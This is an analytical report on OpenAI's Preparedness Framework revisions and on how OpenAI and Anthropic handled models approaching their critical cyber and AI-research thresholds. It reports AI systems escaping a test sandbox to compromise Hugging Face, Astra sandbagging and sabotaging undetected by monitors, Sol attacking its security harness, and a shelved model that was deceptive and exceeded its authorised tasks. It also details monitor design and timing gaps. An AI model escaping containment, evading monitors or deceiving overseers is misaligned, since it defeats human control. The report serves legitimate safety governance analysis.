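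It is less clear whether removing persuasion was a mistake. Oren Etzioni, who founded a nonprofit that fights AI-manipulated content, told Goldman and Kahn that it was, given how persuasive language models were becoming. An AI safety researcher who spoke to them anonymously thought it was reasonable to address persuasion through usage rules, partly because it is hard to test before release. The LessWrong reviewer also agreed with the removal, but had some concern about manipulation and deception. For ordinary propaganda, which opponents can answer, corrections and bans after the fact may be enough.

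The beta's Critical level, by contrast, described a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. That harm might well be irremediable, because the people who would have to undo it could be among those persuaded.

OpenAI loosened its framework by moving nuclear and radiological weapons and autonomous replication to the Research Categories. It moved nuclear and radiological weapons because it cannot fully study them without classified information, and because a weapon also needs materials that are very hard to get. The first reason is about OpenAI's ability to measure the capability, not how dangerous it is. The same is true of the reason for moving autonomous replication, which is that its threat models are "not yet sufficiently mature". Under the beta, a model that could survive and copy itself in the wild with minimal instructions was Critical, and OpenAI could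 not develop it further without sufficient safeguards.

OpenAI also added Research Categories for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on tests, and for models that undermine their own safeguards. These additions tighten the framework a little. If OpenAI finds that a High-capability model can undermine its own safeguards, for example, the company should take that into account when making the case for release.

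### If a rival releases a dangerous model

Version 2 contains a marginal-risk clause, which the beta did not. If another developer creates or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, and then meet three conditions:

1. It judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
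2. It publicly acknowledges the change.
3. It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to back this up.

The clause loosens the framework, although its conditions limit how far. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, told Goldman and Kahn that it foreshadowed a race to the bottom. The LessWrong reviewer liked the clause because a company with a legitimate way to lower its safeguards may find it easier to admit they are inadequate, but did not trust OpenAI to stay more protective than its rivals. The third condition also sets a very low bar if the rival has almost no safeguards.

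Rivals can also affect OpenAI's decisions without the clause. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other things, the existing risk from other companies' models. None of the three conditions applies to that judgement, so OpenAI could give some weight to a rival's carelessness without announcing it.

### Tests, audits and oversight

Many of the remaining changes concern how OpenAI finds out what its models can do, and who else gets to check.

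| Subject | Beta (2023) | Version 2 (2025) | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned models | Evidence of alignment for Critical models | Also safeguards before large-scale internal use of models that are High in cybersecurity | Tightening |
| Publication | No explicit promise to publish results | Test results and reasons for release, with redactions where necessary | Tightening |
| When to test | Throughout training, including whenever effective compute more than doubles | Every frontier model before external release, plus major internal agents and unexpectedly capable updates | Mixed |
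| Fine-tuned models | Tests of versions fine-tuned for particular kinds of misuse | Tests of a version that rarely refuses, with fine-tuning where users could do it themselves | Loosening |
| Outside checks | Independent audits of test results | Outside testing if OpenAI thinks a release warrants it and testers are available | Loosening |
| Forecasts | Monthly reports to leadership and the board, with warnings of rising risk | Work on safeguards starts once a model seems likely to cross a threshold | Loosening |
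| Emergency drills | Recommended at least once a year | Continuous attempts to break the safeguards instead | Loosening |
| Advisory group | Leadership appoints members in consultation with the board | Leadership appoints members | Loosening |

The misalignment row matters most for the future. The beta had a single sentence on whether a model might act dangerously of its own accord. Version 2 includes the possibility that a model could do so inside the company, before any customer has used it. The LessWrong reviewer considered this a major improvement but thought the suggested evidence was weak. For instance, OpenAI might accept good behaviour in tests, but a scheming model could behave well then and cause harm only rarely afterwards.

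Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, was glad overall that the company had updated the framework, but he objected to the change on fine-tuned models and accused OpenAI of "quietly reducing its safety commitments". According to the LessWrong reviewer, OpenAI had never kept its promises to test fine-tuned versions or have its results audited, so the new wording on outside checks was "weaker but more honest". If so, the revision changed little in practice, though it did remove a written promise that critics could cite against the company.

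OpenAI disclosed some of these changes more openly than others. Its announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), mentions the change on persuasion and the new clause on rivals. The change log in version 2 also mentions the end of the drills. Neither mentions that the audits had become optional.

### What the forecast explains

OpenAI gave four reasons for the update: it expected safeguards for stronger models to need more planning, it was releasing models more often, more companies were building advanced AI, and it had learned from experience. As part of the first reason, OpenAI forecast that it was "on the cusp of systems that can do new science" and that these would soon be able to create a meaningful risk of severe harm. Until then, it wrote, its models had been safe in the tracked areas because of their own limitations.

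That forecast explains the most useful parts of version 2. A company doesn't need Safeguards Reports or detailed guidance for the High level while its models are too weak to be dangerous, but it needs both before its first High model arrives. Faster releases explain why OpenAI relies more on automated tests. They also help explain why the company stopped using growth in computing power as a trigger, since new reasoning methods were improving models without as much extra training.

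The forecast does not explain the other changes well. If models were about to become dangerous, independent audits and early warnings were more useful than before. OpenAI also expected systems to become "increasingly agentic", which is hard to reconcile with its decision to stop tracking autonomous replication. It stopped tracking persuasion because of its new criteria, and it added the clause on rivals because the number of developers was growing.

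Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Goldman and Kahn that it would be troubling if companies downgraded risks just as their models approached them. Persuasion fits that description, since OpenAI's models had already reached Medium for it. But OpenAI kept biology and cybersecurity, which had also reached Medium. The risks it kept differ from those it dropped mainly in how well they fit the criteria OpenAI itself wrote.

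### How much does the text guarantee?

In September, researchers at the Australian National University, MIT FutureTech, Vanderbilt University and elsewhere published a more systematic critique, *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri et al., 2025). They used affordance theory, which studies what an object makes it easy or hard for people to do, to assess whether each relevant clause demands an action, requests it, encourages it or merely allows it. They defined a demand as something nobody can work around. They did this analysis for OpenAI's leadership, the Safety Advisory Group and the board's safety committee, and compared the risks the framework covers with a catalogue of 24 kinds of AI risk.

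They reached three main findings:

- The framework requests tests for only a small minority of AI risks, leaving 21 of the 24 categories without priority, and demands none.
- It encourages OpenAI to release models with Medium capabilities for severe harm.
- It allows the chief executive to release even more dangerous models, especially if other developers have done so.

The third finding is the strongest. Version 2 explicitly lets leadership make decisions without the Safety Advisory Group, and the board may reverse those decisions but doesn't have to. The beta contained the same wording. The second finding is less convincing, because the beta also permitted the release of Medium models, and deleting the word "Medium" did not encourage anything new. On the first finding, the framework covers only severe harms, and OpenAI tests for problems such as bias and hallucination elsewhere. Almost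 any voluntary policy would also fail to "demand" anything by this standard, since a company can always ignore its own document. Coggins and colleagues analysed only version 2, so they can show how little it binds OpenAI but not whether it binds the company less than the beta did.

### The first High model

OpenAI's first launch under version 2 was o3 and o4-mini, which it judged to be below High in all three categories. On 18 June 2025, OpenAI forecast in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* that upcoming models would reach High in biology. It had already put early versions of the safeguards needed at that level on o3, although the framework did not yet require them.

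The forecast came true a month later, at least formally, when ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and run code for a user, became the first product that OpenAI classified as High for biological risk (Fortune, 2025). The evidence in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) was ambiguous. On questions about faulty laboratory procedures, the agent did better than OpenAI's earlier models but worse than the median PhD scientist, who scored 42 percent. On ten very hard questions from the biosecurity group SecureBio that required searching the scientific literature, it answered four correctly, compared with an average of 1.5 for o3. Seven outside experts found its knowledge close to a specialist's, but it still made mistakes that could set a semi-experienced person back by months.

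OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It applied the High safeguards anyway, reasoning that several small improvements could together push a model past the threshold even if none looked important alone. This was stricter than the text required, and similar to what Anthropic had done with Claude Opus 4 two months earlier.

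The launch also gave the first real indication of what "sufficiently minimize" means. OpenAI trained the agent to refuse dangerous requests and added two monitors. The first flags anything related to biology, and the second decides whether the answer is safe to show. On a set of deliberately difficult examples, the second monitor caught 84 percent of the dangerous material. The UK AI Security Institute found seven universal jailbreaks that worked on early versions of the product, and OpenAI patched them all.

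OpenAI accepted that other jailbreaks might exist. It argued that they would be hard to find, that it would ban people who tried to find them, and that it could quickly fix any that became public. The last point is weaker than the others because a terrorist would have strong reasons to keep a jailbreak secret. OpenAI's better argument is that making a weapon would take weeks or months of persistent use, which gives the company time to detect it through monitoring. OpenAI did not say how much risk it considered acceptable.

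In one experiment, OpenAI asked people without a biology background to answer questions about producing two known biological agents, with and without the safeguarded product. With the product, average scores rose from 44.7 to 50.5 percent for one agent and fell from 37.8 to 36.9 percent for the other. The study found no large effect, but it was too small to detect anything less and could easily have missed a moderate benefit. OpenAI was therefore making a judgement when it later cited the study as evidence that novices "were unable to gain significant uplift".

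Still, version 2 did better here than the beta probably would have. Under the beta's rules, OpenAI could have rerun its biology tests on the agent with safeguards in place, recorded a lower grade and released it. Instead it published an argument detailed enough for outsiders to find the weak points. OpenAI later treated gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning model in its GPT-5 system, as High in biology too.

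OpenAI did not write safeguards for Critical models, but said it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. In August 2026 it announced that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), but it had already determined that an upcoming model might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

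## What did OpenAI do when a model reached its highest threshold?

Under version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI had to halt development of any model that reached the Critical threshold, the framework's highest, until it had specified the safeguards such a model would need. On 7 August 2026, almost sixteen months after publishing that rule, the company said it could not rule out that an unreleased model called Astra had reached that threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI paused some of its work on Astra but never all of it, held back its largest training run and strengthened its safeguards. It had expected to update the framework before releasing Astra, but it released the model on 3 September without doing so.

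### The rule for Critical models

OpenAI defined a model as having Critical cyber capability if it could do either of two things. The first was to find and exploit zero-days, which are flaws unknown to the software's makers, of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. The second was to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a broad goal. OpenAI feared that one person with such a model could cause a catastrophe by hacking military or industrial systems, or OpenAI's own.

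When a model reaches the highest threshold, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. This requirement takes up one line of a table, and OpenAI didn't say what the standard was.

"Further development" could mean all work on the model or only training that makes it more capable, and it is unclear whether OpenAI could train a successor during the halt. Under a literal reading, the halt ends once the standard is written, although a separate rule requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk while development continues. OpenAI also did not promise to publish the standard.

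OpenAI left the details for the update that it expected to make before any model reached Critical. It did not promise this, but the halt rule makes most sense as a stopgap until the update. OpenAI also required extra safeguards during development for any model "forecasted to reach" Critical, so it had to act before it was certain.

### The Hugging Face incident

The update had to come before the capability, which developed quickly. In December 2025, OpenAI was planning as though each new model could pose a High cyber risk, according to a short Bloomberg item (Coulton, 2025). In February 2026, it released the first model that it treated as High in cybersecurity, and six months later it suspected that Astra was Critical.

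In between, in July, OpenAI disclosed an accident in which models had escaped from an isolated test environment and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The models, which did not include Astra, were being tested on their hacking skills at the time. OpenAI did not notice the intrusion when it happened, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

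One reason is that OpenAI was not monitoring the model. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), an article for The Next Web, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do. That low estimate determined how closely OpenAI watched the model, because the company had concentrated its monitoring on the uses it considered riskiest, mainly frontier training runs and its own staff's use of frontier models.

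OpenAI later tested the safeguards that its commercial products had at the time of the incident and concluded that they would have prevented it. The models therefore had less protection in the laboratory than the versions customers used. Version 2's rule on misaligned models inside the company covered only large-scale use, and a company could easily decide that a test run did not qualify as large-scale.

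Immediately afterwards, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited and secure way to execute code, then decided case by case which other work could resume.

### Four weeks in August

OpenAI's tests of Astra in early August showed large advances in coding and hacking. The company announced its conclusion on 7 August, the day after reaching it, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It introduced stricter controls, including isolated test environments, restricted network access and stronger protection for the model's weights. It paused only those internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet these requirements. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training.

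Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI was slowing down because its framework required it to. But the slowdown was already under way earlier that week, when Michael Dalton, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, told the Black Hat security conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security".

On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave a fuller account. The company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks and learns from the scores it receives. OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold while the company did smaller ones to check how the models behaved. Some Astra training and testing had moved to the more secure environments, but a significant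 number of jobs remained paused. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused any of its development over safety concerns.

The new monitoring starts with classifiers that inspect a model's internal activity at every token, or small chunk of text, it produces. They pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and whatever reasoning is available. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern. In the most serious cases, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and are expected to pause the activity if they can't. Even if OpenAI meets both time limits, a model that can attack other software could spend as long as an hour breaking through a security boundary before anyone stopped it.

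OpenAI estimated that its monitoring system added roughly 20 percent to the inference compute (the computing power used to run models) of the jobs it monitored. The company applied the system to all reinforcement learning and tests with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, its previous leading model. For Astra, the system covered every use with tools.

It isn't clear how much of this slowdown came from the framework. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but on 1 September it wrote that it had paused training for two weeks after the incident to make its systems more secure. The Critical threshold itself brought Astra under the strictest security rules and extended the monitoring. The two-week pause, the most widely reported measure, was probably at least as much a response to the incident as to the framework.

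OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were good enough for release. Two days later it released the model as GPT-6 Astra.

### The evidence that Astra was Critical

OpenAI first ran Astra on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100 percent. A model can do well on such a test by remembering examples from its training data, so OpenAI built another test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra succeeded much more often than Sol and produced far less text. During the test, it also found and used two zero-days (previously unknown flaws), which OpenAI was reporting to the software's maintainers.

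Experts then directed Astra to attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It found previously unknown flaws in both and combined them into complete attacks. One attack escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer. The other gave an ordinary user account full control of the machine.

These results are strong evidence of the kind of ability OpenAI had described, but the threshold refers to "many" critical systems, and the published examples cover only a few. To avoid the label, OpenAI could have argued that Astra had not yet shown enough breadth, but it did not. It had also made its suspicion public within a day, when the label was most inconvenient. By the time it confirmed the finding, the safeguards were ready and the confirmation caused it little trouble.

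### The safeguards

OpenAI identified two ways Astra could cause severe harm. A malicious person might use it to attack others, or Astra might take harmful actions that nobody had authorised. The results below come from *Path to Astra* and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which accompanied the release.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses forbidden cyber requests in jailbreak tests | 59% | 91.5% |
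| Tries to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving a very hard hacking task | 56% | 0% |
| Serious misaligned behaviour flagged in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks | Baseline | About half as many flags |

The first result is a large improvement. The share of requests that got past the model's own refusals fell by almost four-fifths, though about one in twelve still did. If every attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, someone who tried ten times would succeed at least once about 59 percent of the time. Real attempts are not independent, but persistence still helps an attacker. OpenAI therefore also relied on separate classifiers, monitoring across conversations, and a more cautious version of Astra's behaviour for accounts that seemed risky. It initially gave only a small group of testers access to Astra for advanced cybersecurity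 work, and planned to expand that access through Daybreak Blue, its programme for defenders.

OpenAI based the second test on the Hugging Face incident. It used the hardest tasks from the same evaluation, told the models to develop exploits, and turned off its cyber safeguards, so Sol's 56 percent is not a rate for ordinary use. Astra never tried to cheat and still solved some of the tasks. In another test, an automatic reviewer rejected an action Astra proposed, and Astra never tried to get around the decision. These are good results, but OpenAI already knew about this type of failure when it designed the tests, so they are weaker evidence about failures nobody has seen yet.

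On the day of the release, OpenAI disclosed that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. Astra had more control over its chain of thought, the written reasoning that the monitors read, and was less likely to put incriminating information there. When OpenAI pushed it to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately do badly on tests without being caught. It could also sometimes carry out sabotage that the company's internal monitors missed. OpenAI found no sign that Astra was hiding messages inside ordinary-looking text.

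Under version 2, OpenAI had to account for such an ability in its case for release. The company argued that Astra evaded the monitors largely when told to, and that without such instructions it broke security rules less often than Sol. That argument is reasonable, but it relies less on monitoring and more on alignment, meaning whether the model is disposed to behave well. Much of the evidence for Astra's alignment comes from tests, and a model that can underperform undetected might also be able to behave well just for a test. Nothing OpenAI reported suggests that Astra was doing this, but the company concluded that it needed ways to check alignment beyond reading a model's reasoning.

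### Did OpenAI keep to its own text?

OpenAI did not halt development in the ordinary sense, because some training and testing of Astra continued throughout August under stricter controls. The best defence is that the requirement to halt applies to a model that has reached Critical, and until 1 September OpenAI had only failed to rule out that Astra had. For a model in that position, version 2 requires extra safeguards at most. OpenAI added many, so on this reading it did more than it had to.

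The halt would then never have applied to Astra, because OpenAI confirmed that the model was Critical in the same announcement in which it declared the safeguards sufficient. A developer that can keep working while it investigates will never have to stop if it finishes its safeguards before its investigation. OpenAI's quick disclosure on 7 August suggests it was not exploiting this loophole, but OpenAI or another company could do so in the future.

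The large training run is harder to defend. It was for future versions of Astra, and OpenAI restarted it four days before confirming that Astra was Critical. If "further development" includes building a more capable successor, the rule required OpenAI to specify a Critical standard before restarting the run.

OpenAI said it restarted the run after putting new safety and security requirements in place, so its staff evidently had some standard to meet. It also published descriptions of the types of isolation and monitoring it used. But it did not publish a standard that an outsider could check Astra against, such as a required refusal rate or how much evidence of alignment was enough. It justified the release by saying that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, the same phrase it uses for High models.

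When OpenAI restarted the large run, it probably had demanding requirements that it was revising as it went along, rather than a specified Critical standard in the sense that version 2 implies. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on 28 September, a month after the restart, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a full argument from evidence of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power, though OpenAI called this an "aspirational north star". OpenAI offered some initial guidelines and said it was still "working on a framework to codify these practices".

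The lack of an update is harder to dispute, because *Path to Astra* linked to the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework. The company had also promised to review the framework at least once a year, so a review was due by April 2026, but if one took place, it did not lead to a new version. Publishing the standard first would have let outsiders judge it before they knew whether Astra would pass. Instead, OpenAI developed the requirements and decided that Astra met them within the same four weeks.

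OpenAI had already rewritten the framework in 2025, when it expected models to become dangerous soon, and it chose to leave the Critical standard for later. Axios and Constantin were therefore too generous to the company when they explained the newly planned rewrite by noting that most of the framework dated from 2023, when the dangers were largely theoretical.

In the terms used for other revisions, this was mostly reinterpretation. The text still called for a halt, but OpenAI loosened the commitment by stopping only the work that did not meet its new controls. However, its monitoring and its demands for evidence of alignment during training went well beyond anything it had written down for High models. The result may have been safer than a literal halt, which OpenAI could have ended by writing a weak standard, but it was also much less predictable.

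### What observers made of the pause

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, called the pause a positive sign and a possible example for others. Axios reported her argument that good pacing means laboratories give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, whether by choice or because they have to, rather than delaying for a fixed period. By that measure, August went fairly well, because OpenAI took time it had not planned to take, spent heavily on security and delayed its most important model.

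Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, also considered it a legitimate effort, but said more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause. Several senior safety staff had recently left, including Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led AI safety teams. Freedman expected the length and rigour of such efforts to depend on market pressure and on how hard it is for a company to verify alignment internally, two factors that have little to do with a framework's wording.

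Critics had reason to ask who was applying that wording. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that in July, a month before the Astra finding, OpenAI had disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained. Even if it did, the company was relying on its internal judgement more than ever, because it had no published standard for a Critical model.

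Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, presented the pause as the company keeping its word, writing that "we always said we would take action" if capabilities outpaced safety. He also told the journalist Alex Heath that OpenAI's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment". Four days before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic had said that its own safeguards made such a pause unnecessary. Axios observed, however, that neither company was stopping.

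### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the next version of the model (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said it had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do.

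This is better evidence of OpenAI's seriousness than the August pause, because the model had apparently failed a test and the company accepted the result. It also makes the alignment claims for GPT-6 Astra more believable, since the tests can evidently produce results OpenAI does not want. But outsiders could not have predicted the decision from version 2, which has no pass mark for alignment. They still can't tell how far GPT-6.1 Astra fell short, or whether a smaller shortfall would have been acceptable.

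OpenAI continued with other models after the decision. Its *Safety* newsroom listed a safety report for GPT-6.1 Terra, another model of that generation, on 26 October. GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November.

### Still version 2 in December

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, brings together the company's new practices and organises them by stage. During research, OpenAI keeps models in isolated environments. It tests their alignment and monitors their behaviour before and during use by its own staff, and after release it protects against misuse and misalignment. OpenAI acknowledged that the stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

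Some of the details go further than the August measures. OpenAI now trains models in environments with no internet connection, and work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, according to the Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). For research work, the company can also cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. That figure replaces only part of August's hour, because it is counted from the order rather than from the model's misbehavior. The automatic stop is the more important advance because it doesn't require a person's decision.

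None of this was a new Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's newsroom listed no new version among its safety posts from 7 October to 9 November, although OpenAI updated its Model Spec, the separate document on how its models should behave, on 29 October. The November post explained what OpenAI does without replacing the framework's rules. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI (2026) published in May, is also a separate document, and explains how the company's practices align with new legal requirements in California and the European Union. OpenAI said then that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation". The *Frontier Governance Framework* states that OpenAI intended to keep developing the older document alongside the new one.

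OpenAI appears not to have published a third version by early December, more than three months after it said it would revise the framework. It had partly turned its attention to rules for the whole industry. In September, OpenAI said it would press for compatible international approaches to deciding "when and how development should slow or stop", and backed stronger legislation in California. On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared safety standards and argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

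Common standards could ease the competitive pressure that Anthropic cited when it dropped its promise to pause. But OpenAI could have published its own standard for Critical models without an international agreement. Until it publishes one, the written rule for the next Critical model is still the line from April 2025, and OpenAI's conduct in August is the only guide to how it will interpret "halt".

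## What happened as AI neared the thresholds for speeding up AI research?

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met the AI research threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy. It based this finding on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build next, not on any existing model. Once the threshold was met, the policy called for monitoring, security research and reports, and Anthropic continued development.

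Developers watch for AI that can speed up AI research because it would make all other capabilities arrive sooner, leaving less time to build safeguards against them. The threshold is also unusually hard to test because it concerns the pace of research across a whole company, whereas a biology threshold concerns what one model can help one person do. To apply it, the company has to estimate how fast its research would move without AI.

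### Anthropic's changing definitions

In version 2.0 of its policy, in October 2024, Anthropic said a model would reach the threshold for speeding up AI research if it could either fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher or dramatically accelerate "effective scaling", the growth of effective compute. It defined dramatic acceleration as two years of growth in one year, based on the average rate between early 2018 and early 2024. Anthropic estimated that rate at about 35-fold a year, so the second test required roughly a thousandfold increase in one year (35 × 35 = 1,225).

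In March 2025, Anthropic split its AI research threshold in two in version 2.1 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Automating entry-level research became AI R&D-4, and dramatic acceleration became AI R&D-5, each with its own required safeguards. The split made sense because a model might do a junior researcher's job long before it doubled the pace of the whole field.

Anthropic dropped the lower threshold, for entry-level research, in version 3.0 (February 2026). The closest equivalent was a new entry on sabotage by AI systems with wide access to sensitive assets. For the pace of research, Anthropic now asked whether AI could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers found this ambiguous, and five weeks later, in version 3.1, Anthropic specified that it meant the pace of progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity.

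The threshold's wording had become more elaborate by November, when *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) described two ways to reach it. One is a model that could do the work of Anthropic's whole research and engineering staff for a comparable price, which is a much higher bar than doing the work of one entry-level researcher. The other is a doubling in the pace of progress, which Anthropic must "observe or expect", relative to both the pace it would expect without much help from AI and the fastest sustained pace it has seen without such help. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

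Using the fastest human-driven period as a baseline makes the threshold harder to reach if that period was faster than the 2018–2024 average. But AI only has to supply a substantial part of the doubling, which is easier than supplying all of it.

### Why doubling progress is harder than doubling productivity

A simple model shows how much Anthropic's clarification in version 3.1 could matter. Suppose progress depends equally on research labour and computing power, so that

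progress = √(labour × compute).

If AI tools double what researchers get done while compute stays the same, progress speeds up by a factor of √2, or about 1.4. Doubling the pace of progress would take four times the effective labour, so that is when the company reaches the threshold on Anthropic's reading. On the productivity reading, it reaches the threshold at twice the labour. If AI were doubling effective labour every year, the clarification would delay the threshold by a year.

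The equal weighting is only an illustration. If labour counted for 70 percent and compute for 30 percent, doubling progress would take about 2.7 times as much labour. With the weights reversed, it would take about ten times as much. So how long the delay lasts depends on how much a shortage of chips limits research, and a company could have very productive AI researchers for some time without reaching the threshold.

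Anthropic's reading is still defensible. Faster progress leaves less time to prepare safeguards, and productivity matters mainly because it speeds up progress. The drawback is that a measure of total progress rises only after the more productive researchers have already built something.

### When Anthropic could no longer rule it out

Anthropic first had difficulty with the lower threshold, AI R&D-4. Under version 2.2, once a model crossed it, the company had to make an affirmative case identifying the most immediate risks from a model with misaligned goals and explaining how it had mitigated them. Anthropic concluded that neither Claude Opus 4.5 nor Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold, but found this harder to show with confidence each time.

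When Anthropic launched Opus 4.5, it promised a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. It published one for Opus 4.6 on 10 February 2026. These reports served much of the purpose of the affirmative case, but Anthropic no longer had to decide first that a model had crossed the threshold. In practice, this made the commitment stricter without changing its text, which is rare.

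Two weeks later, Anthropic removed the threshold from its policy. The timing looks bad, since the company was just then losing the ability to show that its models were below the threshold. However, it kept the duty to report on sabotage, which was the main requirement that crossing the threshold would have added.

The weakness of the old evidence became clear when METR reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic had based part of its case on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the survey showed little about the overall risk, because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse and the framing was poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR's earlier research had found that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such questions.

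METR also objected that Anthropic had focused on full automation and overlooked the danger of a large speed-up before then. On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have rejected the conclusion that the risk was very low. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key area of research.

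### Faster progress with a disputed cause

By the time of Claude Mythos Preview, capability scores were rising 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast as before, according to *Overview*, a summary of that model's system card. The figure depends on where Anthropic placed the start of the faster trend. Anthropic attributed the acceleration to advances by human researchers, so it still concluded that the model was below the threshold, though with less confidence than ever.

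The cause of the research progress therefore mattered more than its speed, and an outsider can hardly check the cause. For example, a person might develop a new training method using Claude to write the code, run the experiments and discard the bad ideas. Anthropic then has to decide how much of the credit belongs to Claude.

Anthropic judged Claude Mythos 5 to be well below its human engineers in AI research, and METR's tests supported this judgment. Anthropic also found that Claude Opus 5 had similar research abilities and was not close to substituting for its scientists and engineers. Mowshowitz noted a jump in one test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers. Mythos Preview scored 54.8 percent and Mythos 5 scored 50.3 percent, but an internal model called Model 2 scored 62.8 percent. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* observed that the company's best tests of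 research tasks had saturated, so they could no longer measure how far a strong model had advanced.

In the public version of that month's risk report, Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. It also said Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code that went into its production systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version, Anthropic's central estimate of the speedup was just below a factor of two, and that Anthropic thought this estimate more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

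METR had access to the private version, and calculated from Anthropic's own figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. Measurements of this kind aren't precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but said Anthropic might plausibly have crossed its threshold by then. Most of the researchers involved, at both organisations, leaned towards thinking it had not. METR's disagreement with Anthropic was mainly about the public wording, "less than 2", which was probably true but hid from readers how close the company thought it was to the threshold.

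### What METR found inside Anthropic

METR had unusually good access to Anthropic for its November estimate, which did much to shorten the AI Futures Project's forecasts. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, spent more than eleven weeks at Anthropic from August to October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI.

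The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025. The 95 percent confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that Anthropic's models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

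This estimate is too uncertain to show whether the company's speed-up is above or below twofold. The answer also depends on how much of the doubling has to come from AI. If AI has to double progress by itself, the 1.7-fold speed-up that the AI Futures Project credited to AI alone falls short. In the square-root model, that speed-up corresponds to almost three times the research labour. If the total pace has to double and AI has to supply a substantial part, METR's figure of 1.9 is close enough to leave the question open.

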